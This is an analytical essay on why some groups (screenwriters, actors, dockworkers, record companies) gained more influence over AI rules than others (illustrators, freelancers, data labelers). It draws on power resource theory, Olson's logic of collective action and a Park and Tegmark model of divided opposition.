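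This objection is strongest for record labels and other rights holders that want to sell licenses. It is weaker for an illustrator who wants to refuse training altogether, or for an actor who fears that synthetic performers will take her work. Like the safety campaigners, they want to stop some uses of AI, no matter how much money they are offered. But their aims differ, because removing the illustrator's pictures from the training data would not make the model any safer.

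SB 1047 is good evidence that entertainers and AI safety campaigners sympathized with each other, but it doesn't show much about whether their alliance would last, because the entertainers did not have to give up anything to support the bill. Preemption is a harder test because the two groups' interests could diverge. Both had the same reason to oppose the moratorium when it threatened all state AI laws. But Blackburn twice offered to accept a pause if it spared artists and children, and either version could have suspended state laws on catastrophic risk. The June 2026 package contained much the same bargain.

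Blackburn and the White House proposed these trades, and there is no sign that SAG-AFTRA agreed to give up state safety laws for the NO FAKES Act. The union may never have to choose between them, because under floor preemption Congress could pass the act and states could still keep stronger safety laws.

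## Which groups gained influence over AI rules, and why

In 2025 senators rewrote a proposed ban on state AI laws to satisfy Nashville's musicians. By then, illustrators, whose pictures were used to train some of the first popular image generators, had won little more than the option to keep their work out of one company's next model. Both groups had serious complaints, but they differed in what they could withhold, who their allies were and which legal rights they could enforce.

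### Five sources of power

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2015), in *Working Class Power, Capitalist Class Interests*, separates structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by forming unions, parties and other organizations. Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018), in *The Power Resources Approach*, add legal rights, alliances and the ability to win public arguments. That makes five resources a group might use to influence AI rules:

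- Labor that an employer cannot quickly replace. This is Wright's structural power. It can come from scarce skills, or from a job in which a small stoppage halts a much larger operation.
- An organization able to act together. This is Wright's associational power. It depends on members and money, and also on whether members will actually strike.
- An existing legal right. Schmalz and colleagues mean labor rights, which workers can still use when their union is weak. Copyright and the right of publicity can serve the same purpose, though they come from outside labor law.
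- A powerful ally with the same interest, such as another union, an industry or a senator.
- Public visibility. Workers who cannot stop production may still embarrass a company or persuade voters that it is acting unfairly.

A list like this doesn't predict which resource will work. Milkman (2024) makes this criticism in *Power resource theory and the 21st century US labor movement* and adds that researchers who use the approach tend to neglect employers' power, sudden crises and leadership. All three mattered in Hollywood. The studios bargained as a bloc, production fell sharply after 2022, and the writers' leaders made an unfamiliar technology a cause that members would picket for.

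### Why three record companies organize more easily than 10,000 illustrators

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually don't act on a common interest, even when every member agrees on the goal.

Suppose a new rule would be worth $500 to each of 10,000 illustrators and would cost $1 million to win. Together they would gain $5 million, so the campaign is worthwhile for the group. But one illustrator's $100 donation hardly changes the chance of success, and those who give nothing get the same $500 if the campaign succeeds, so many will leave the cost to others. If the same $5 million were split equally among three record companies, each would gain about $1.67 million, and any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign.

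Olson thought a large group needs either compulsion or a separate reward for contributors. He concluded that unions usually cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership. He also suggested big lobbying organizations get their strength as a by-product of providing other services. The Authors Guild fits that description fairly well, because a writer may join for legal advice and end up paying for a campaign on AI.

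The case against Anthropic avoided the problem in another way. No author had to raise money from thousands of others, because the prospect of a large fee attracted lawyers. Illustrators with unregistered pictures could offer a law firm only the prospect of a much smaller fee.

The theory also helps explain why open letters attract so many names and so often fail. Signing requires almost no sacrifice, so a large group can do it without compulsion. For the same reason, a company can learn little from 50,000 signatures about how many people would give up income for the cause.

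### Film workers compared with artists outside union contracts

A studio cannot film a scene if the actor stops work, and it eventually runs out of scripts if writers do. But a client whose illustrator refuses a commission can hire someone else or use an image generator. Copyright gives illustrators little help if the client only wants the illustrator's style.

The writers' fee rule protects screenwriters from a pay cut that freelance translators can face. A publisher can have AI translate a book and then offer a translator a smaller fee to correct the result. If the full translation would have cost $5,000 and the correction costs $2,000, the publisher saves $3,000. A Hollywood studio can't reduce a writer's minimum fee by having AI draft the script first. Translators face much the same technology as screenwriters, but US freelancers have no union contract that sets a fee for correcting a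 machine's draft.

Visual-effects artists often work for outside suppliers, so the studio that decides how much AI to use is not their employer. If they strike, the studio may move the work to another supplier, perhaps in another country. Picketing the studio may also be illegal, because labor law restricts attempts to force neutral companies into a dispute.

Freelance voice actors have little bargaining power, but they benefit from laws that stronger groups helped win, such as California's AB 2602 and Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Neither law requires publishers to hire narrators instead of buying synthetic voices.

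Support for unions doesn't always lead to organizing. In a 2024 survey of game developers that Kyi and colleagues cite, 57% thought unionization was important, but only 23% either belonged to a union or said that people at work had discussed it. The gap between wanting a union and having one is probably wider than these figures suggest, because the 23% includes people whose workplaces had only discussed unionizing, which is much easier than forming a union.

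Union membership is also uncommon in the wider US workforce. Milkman puts it at 10% of all workers and 6% in the private sector. Brookings, quoted by Queen Mary University of London, warned in 2024 that most workers whose jobs generative AI disrupts will very likely be unable to bargain as the writers did.

### What the income and job figures can show

The evidence of lost income is strongest for freelancers, whom the Hollywood contracts don't protect. But the study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that Marciniak summarizes doesn't show how much a particular illustrator or translator lost, or whether a contract would have prevented the loss.

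Forecasts are less useful. Kyi and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI would affect or replace more than 203,000 US entertainment jobs by 2026, but that total doesn't separate the jobs AI would change from those it would eliminate.

Entertainment jobs in Los Angeles fell by 25% between 2022 and 2025, according to an Otis College of Art and Design report. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, quotes the report from *The Hollywood Reporter*. The drop is a poor measure of AI's effect because production fell overall.

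### Why freelancers cannot simply agree on a price

Freelancers lack the antitrust exemption that protects unionized employees. If 1,000 illustrators agree to refuse any training license below $500, they may look like a cartel of small businesses, even if they are poor and the buyer is one of the world's richest companies.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that writers, journalists, researchers and others pool their work and let trusted organizations negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses. They think fear of antitrust law may be the most basic obstacle, and ask regulators to declare such groups lawful. US states might also help through Parker immunity, a doctrine that shields some anticompetitive arrangements a state has authorized.

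Even if the 1,000 illustrators could lawfully hold out together for $500, the AI company might need only 600 of them and offer $300 to the first 600 who accept. Each illustrator would then have a reason to accept before the places ran out. Music collecting societies such as Germany's GEMA avoid this by taking over their members' rights, so a composer cannot separately offer a lower price. An illustrators' organization would need similar authority, but many artists who campaign for individual consent might not want to grant it.

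### Dockworkers, truck drivers and data labelers

US dockworkers had much more power than any group of artists. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at Atlantic and Gulf Coast ports, struck for three days. The strike disrupted half of US container trade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US East, Gulf Coast dockworkers ratify 6-year contract*. Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025) reported that shipping prices jumped and cargo piled up at about three dozen ports. The writers had to strike for 148 days to get their deal, partly because studios still had finished shows to release, while importers with ships waiting offshore have much less time.

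The three-day strike produced an agreement on pay, a 62% raise over six years, but left automation unresolved. The two sides settled that issue in January 2025, under the threat of a second strike. Supply Chain Dive cites the union's executive vice president as saying that the contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without human interaction. Employers must also consult the union much earlier before buying new technology.

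The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) overstates these terms when it calls them "full protections against automation." Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted* says the deal sets out how employers can introduce semi-automated cranes, and FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that employers won limited rights to automate. Still, the union won a ban on the most complete form of automation until September 2030, whereas the actors got no ban on synthetic performers. Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance* reports that several West Coast terminals are already fully automated or nearly so.

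The dockworkers also had a powerful ally in Donald Trump, who met their leaders in December 2024 and backed their position on automation. The union called his support a major boost. He did not give creative workers the same support. As president, he later said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book their models learn from.

Truck drivers can stop a trucking company's freight by striking, but a strike has little effect on a new firm that runs driverless trucks and never employed them. Drivers need a law to keep a person in the cab. Actors are in a similar position with AI developers, because neither group can win much by refusing to work for a company that isn't trying to hire them.

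Data labelers in Kenya and elsewhere tag images and rate answers so that developers can train AI systems. Developers need this work, but they often buy it through outsourcing firms and can move the contract to another country, which weakens the structural power labelers would otherwise have. A strike in Nairobi might only speed up the move. Dockworkers have an advantage that labelers would find hard to match even with an equally strong union, because a port cannot relocate.

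### Resources and results

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. Record companies appear for comparison, though they are rights holders and not artists.

| Group | What it could withhold | Organization | Useful legal right | Main ally | Public attention | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV writers | Scripts | Union | Bargaining | Striking actors | High | Full fees for work on AI drafts; almost nothing on training |
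| Film and TV actors | Performances, permission to copy them | Union | Bargaining, publicity | Striking writers | High | Consent and pay for replicas |
| Game performers | Performances, permission to copy them | Union | Bargaining, publicity | Few | Moderate | Consent and pay for replicas, after a long strike |
| Film crews and animators | Labor | Union | Bargaining | Other unions | Low | Consultation, but no right to refuse AI |
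| Book authors | Little, since developers had the books | Associations, class-action lawyers | Registered copyright | Publishers | High | $1.5 billion for past piracy |
| Illustrators | Little | Weak | Copyright, but not in style | Few | Moderate | A voluntary opt-out; a lawsuit that reached discovery |
| Record companies | Catalogs | Three large firms | Copyright | Musicians | Moderate | Continuing licenses |
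| Dockworkers | Labor at ports | Union | Bargaining | President Trump | High | No fully automated terminals until 2030 |

Crews' contract lets a studio require them to use AI, which is the hardest outcome to explain with Wright's two kinds of power. Crews have a union, and a film set cannot run without camera operators and electricians, so they would seem to have nearly as much power as the actors. One likely reason for the difference is that crews can withhold only their labor, while actors can also refuse to let a studio copy their voice or face, even after a strike ends. Animation voice actors had the same advantage over animators, though they also benefited from the film actors' strike.

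Structural power can shrink as the technology improves. A strike hurts a studio less if it can keep working with replicas or synthetic performers, and a port with fully automated terminals could run for longer without dockworkers. Unions therefore have a good reason to negotiate over automation early, since the outcome also affects how much they can win next time. OnLabor's *Hollywood Unions Take on AI and Win* notes that the 2023 contracts did not ban AI but gave the unions a continuing role in how studios use it.

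These cases cannot show how much each resource helped. The most successful workers had several at once, so we can't tell whether dockworkers would have won without Trump or actors without the writers' strike. The sample is also only eight groups, included because they left a public record, and it may miss well-organized groups that failed without leaving one. Anyone who rates a group's power after seeing the result may also adjust the rating to fit. A fairer test would be to rate several unions before their next negotiations and then compare the predictions with the contracts.

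### A model of divided opposition

People whose jobs AI threatens often don't form alliances, even though alliances seem to matter a great deal. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why.

In the model, the workers' side wants to limit AI to uses that help workers, and the AI side wants to replace workers without such limits. The workers' side has *m* separate parts and the AI side has *n*. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and the AI side's total strength is *s* times the workers' total. They fight a series of battles along a line, and each victory moves the front by one position. The workers' side wins the conflict if it advances *n* positions from the start, and loses if it falls back *m*.

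In the simplest version, the workers' side wins a single battle with probability 1 ÷ (1 + *sm/n*). Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

*q* = [1 − (*sm/n*)^*m*] ÷ [1 − (*sm/n*)^(*m+n*)]

unless *sm* equals *n*, when the chance is *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*).

Suppose the AI side is four times as strong but has ten parts:

| Parts on the workers' side | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
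|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 39% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.1% |

Park and Tegmark prove that when the AI side is strong enough, the workers' side has its best chance if it is completely united. Against a weak opponent, a divided movement may do better because it can lose more battles before it is defeated.

In the model, factions unite only if every member agrees to bear the cost, and a member agrees only if the expected benefit exceeds that cost. Suppose winning would be worth $10,000 a year to an illustrator, and uniting two factions would raise the chance of winning from 39% to 60%, as in the table. An illustrator who discounts the future by about 5% a year would give up as much as $41,600 to unite. One who discounts it by about 39% a year, perhaps because they need money soon for rent, would give up at most $3,300.

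The model therefore predicts that people will not join a campaign if they care little about the future, underestimate how much AI will harm them, or expect to gain from it. It also predicts that they will not join if they think the campaign is certain to win or certain to lose, because joining then seems to make no difference.

Some evidence suggests that fatalism had an effect. Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector* describes a study of the actors' 2023 contract, based on union messages, official documents and news coverage. The researchers concluded that a widespread belief that AI was inevitable had significantly affected the bargaining. But the actors' leaders also had practical reasons not to seek a ban on AI, including the likelihood that companies outside the contract would keep using it.

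The result in the table depends heavily on the assumption that the AI side stays divided into ten parts whatever its opponents do. If the AI side also unites, a united workers' movement wins only 20% of the time instead of 60%. This is a real possibility, since technology companies do sometimes lobby together. The historical support is also thin, consisting of selected examples such as Napoleon's campaigns and the plastics industry's promotion of recycling.

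### Did the studios fight the wrong opponent?

Park and Tegmark apply the model to the 2023 strikes. They suggest that the studios underestimated the danger from AI video companies and so fought their own writers and actors instead of joining forces with them. They rely on Justine Bateman, the actor and filmmaker who later criticized the actors' deal. She thought the studios expected to beat the AI companies by adopting the technology, and predicted that the AI companies would take the studios' business.

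Later events partly support her view. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, and the studios complained about Sora 2 that autumn. But Disney also agreed to license its characters to OpenAI, though the deal later collapsed. A studio can lose audiences to AI video and also save money by using AI in its own productions, so it may have good reason to fight the technology in one place and buy it in another. In the model, a member can gain from AI but can't belong to both sides.

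The larger difficulty with an alliance between writers and studios is that the writers won their AI terms by striking against the studios. If they had put unity with the studios first in May 2023, they would have had little more than the annual meetings the studios were offering. Workers and employers can share an opponent and still disagree about who should pay to fight it or who should collect the money afterward. The two groups did cooperate on the NO FAKES Act, where they wanted nearly the same rule. To work together on AI training, they would first have to agree on how to divide the license fees.

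Bateman also predicted that within three years the unions would lose the leverage they had in 2023. In 2026 the writers won little on AI, which fits her prediction, but the actors secured stricter rules on synthetic performers without a strike.

### Should the people affected write the rules?

Workers often see harms that legislators would miss. The actors knew that a studio could call an old scan an independently created replica, and the writers knew how an AI draft could reduce a later writer's credit. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) goes further, arguing that unions bargaining over AI act as representatives of the people, so agencies should not override what they negotiate.

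Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points to the rights to information, consultation, collective bargaining and fair working conditions in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These rights give workers a basis for asking an employer to negotiate over AI, though the Charter does not always bind private companies directly.

Vincent and colleagues offer an economic argument for collective bargaining that doesn't depend on sympathy for artists. Anyone can copy information cheaply, so competition pushes its price toward zero and leaves people with little reason to produce more of it. If AI companies take most of the value of new writing and research, they may eventually run short of good material. Collective bargaining would keep some of the money with the people who produce that material. The argument is plausible, but the paper is a proposal and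 does not test whether bargaining would increase the supply of new work.

The main objection, which follows from Olson, is that groups that organize well can win rules whose burdens fall on people who don't organize at all. His book has a section on "forgotten groups" that "suffer in silence." Vincent and colleagues partly accept this objection in a footnote, warning that collective action by labor could create an unhealthy "labor cartel." The dockworkers' contract, for example, may keep shipping more expensive than it would be with automated ports, and shoppers took no part in the negotiations.

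Training licenses could have a similar effect. At $100 a book, a license for 500,000 books would cost $50 million. Anthropic could pay that easily, but its small competitors and most universities could not. New artists might also lose, because a novelist with one book has almost nothing to license, while a large publisher can license its whole catalog and use the money to promote established names.

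A small case from 2023 shows how a campaign can stop something fairly harmless. Benji Smith's website Prosecraft analyzed about 25,000 books and published statistics such as their word counts and use of adverbs. Park and Tegmark describe how authors discovered that he had used their work without consent, and how their anger persuaded him to close the site. The authors had a legitimate complaint about permission. But the site took few, if any, sales from their books, because such statistics are a poor substitute for reading them, and its closure deprived readers and researchers of a tool.

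The case for letting workers shape the rules is strongest when a rule mainly governs their own jobs. If a studio agrees to pay an actor for a replica, most of the cost falls on a company that took part in the negotiations and could refuse. The case is weaker for a change in copyright law, which binds libraries, universities and future artists who took no part. Legislators could reduce the burden on outsiders by exempting noncommercial research and letting small developers pay less, while still requiring the largest companies to pay. New artists would be harder to protect, because artists' unions and associations answer to their current members.
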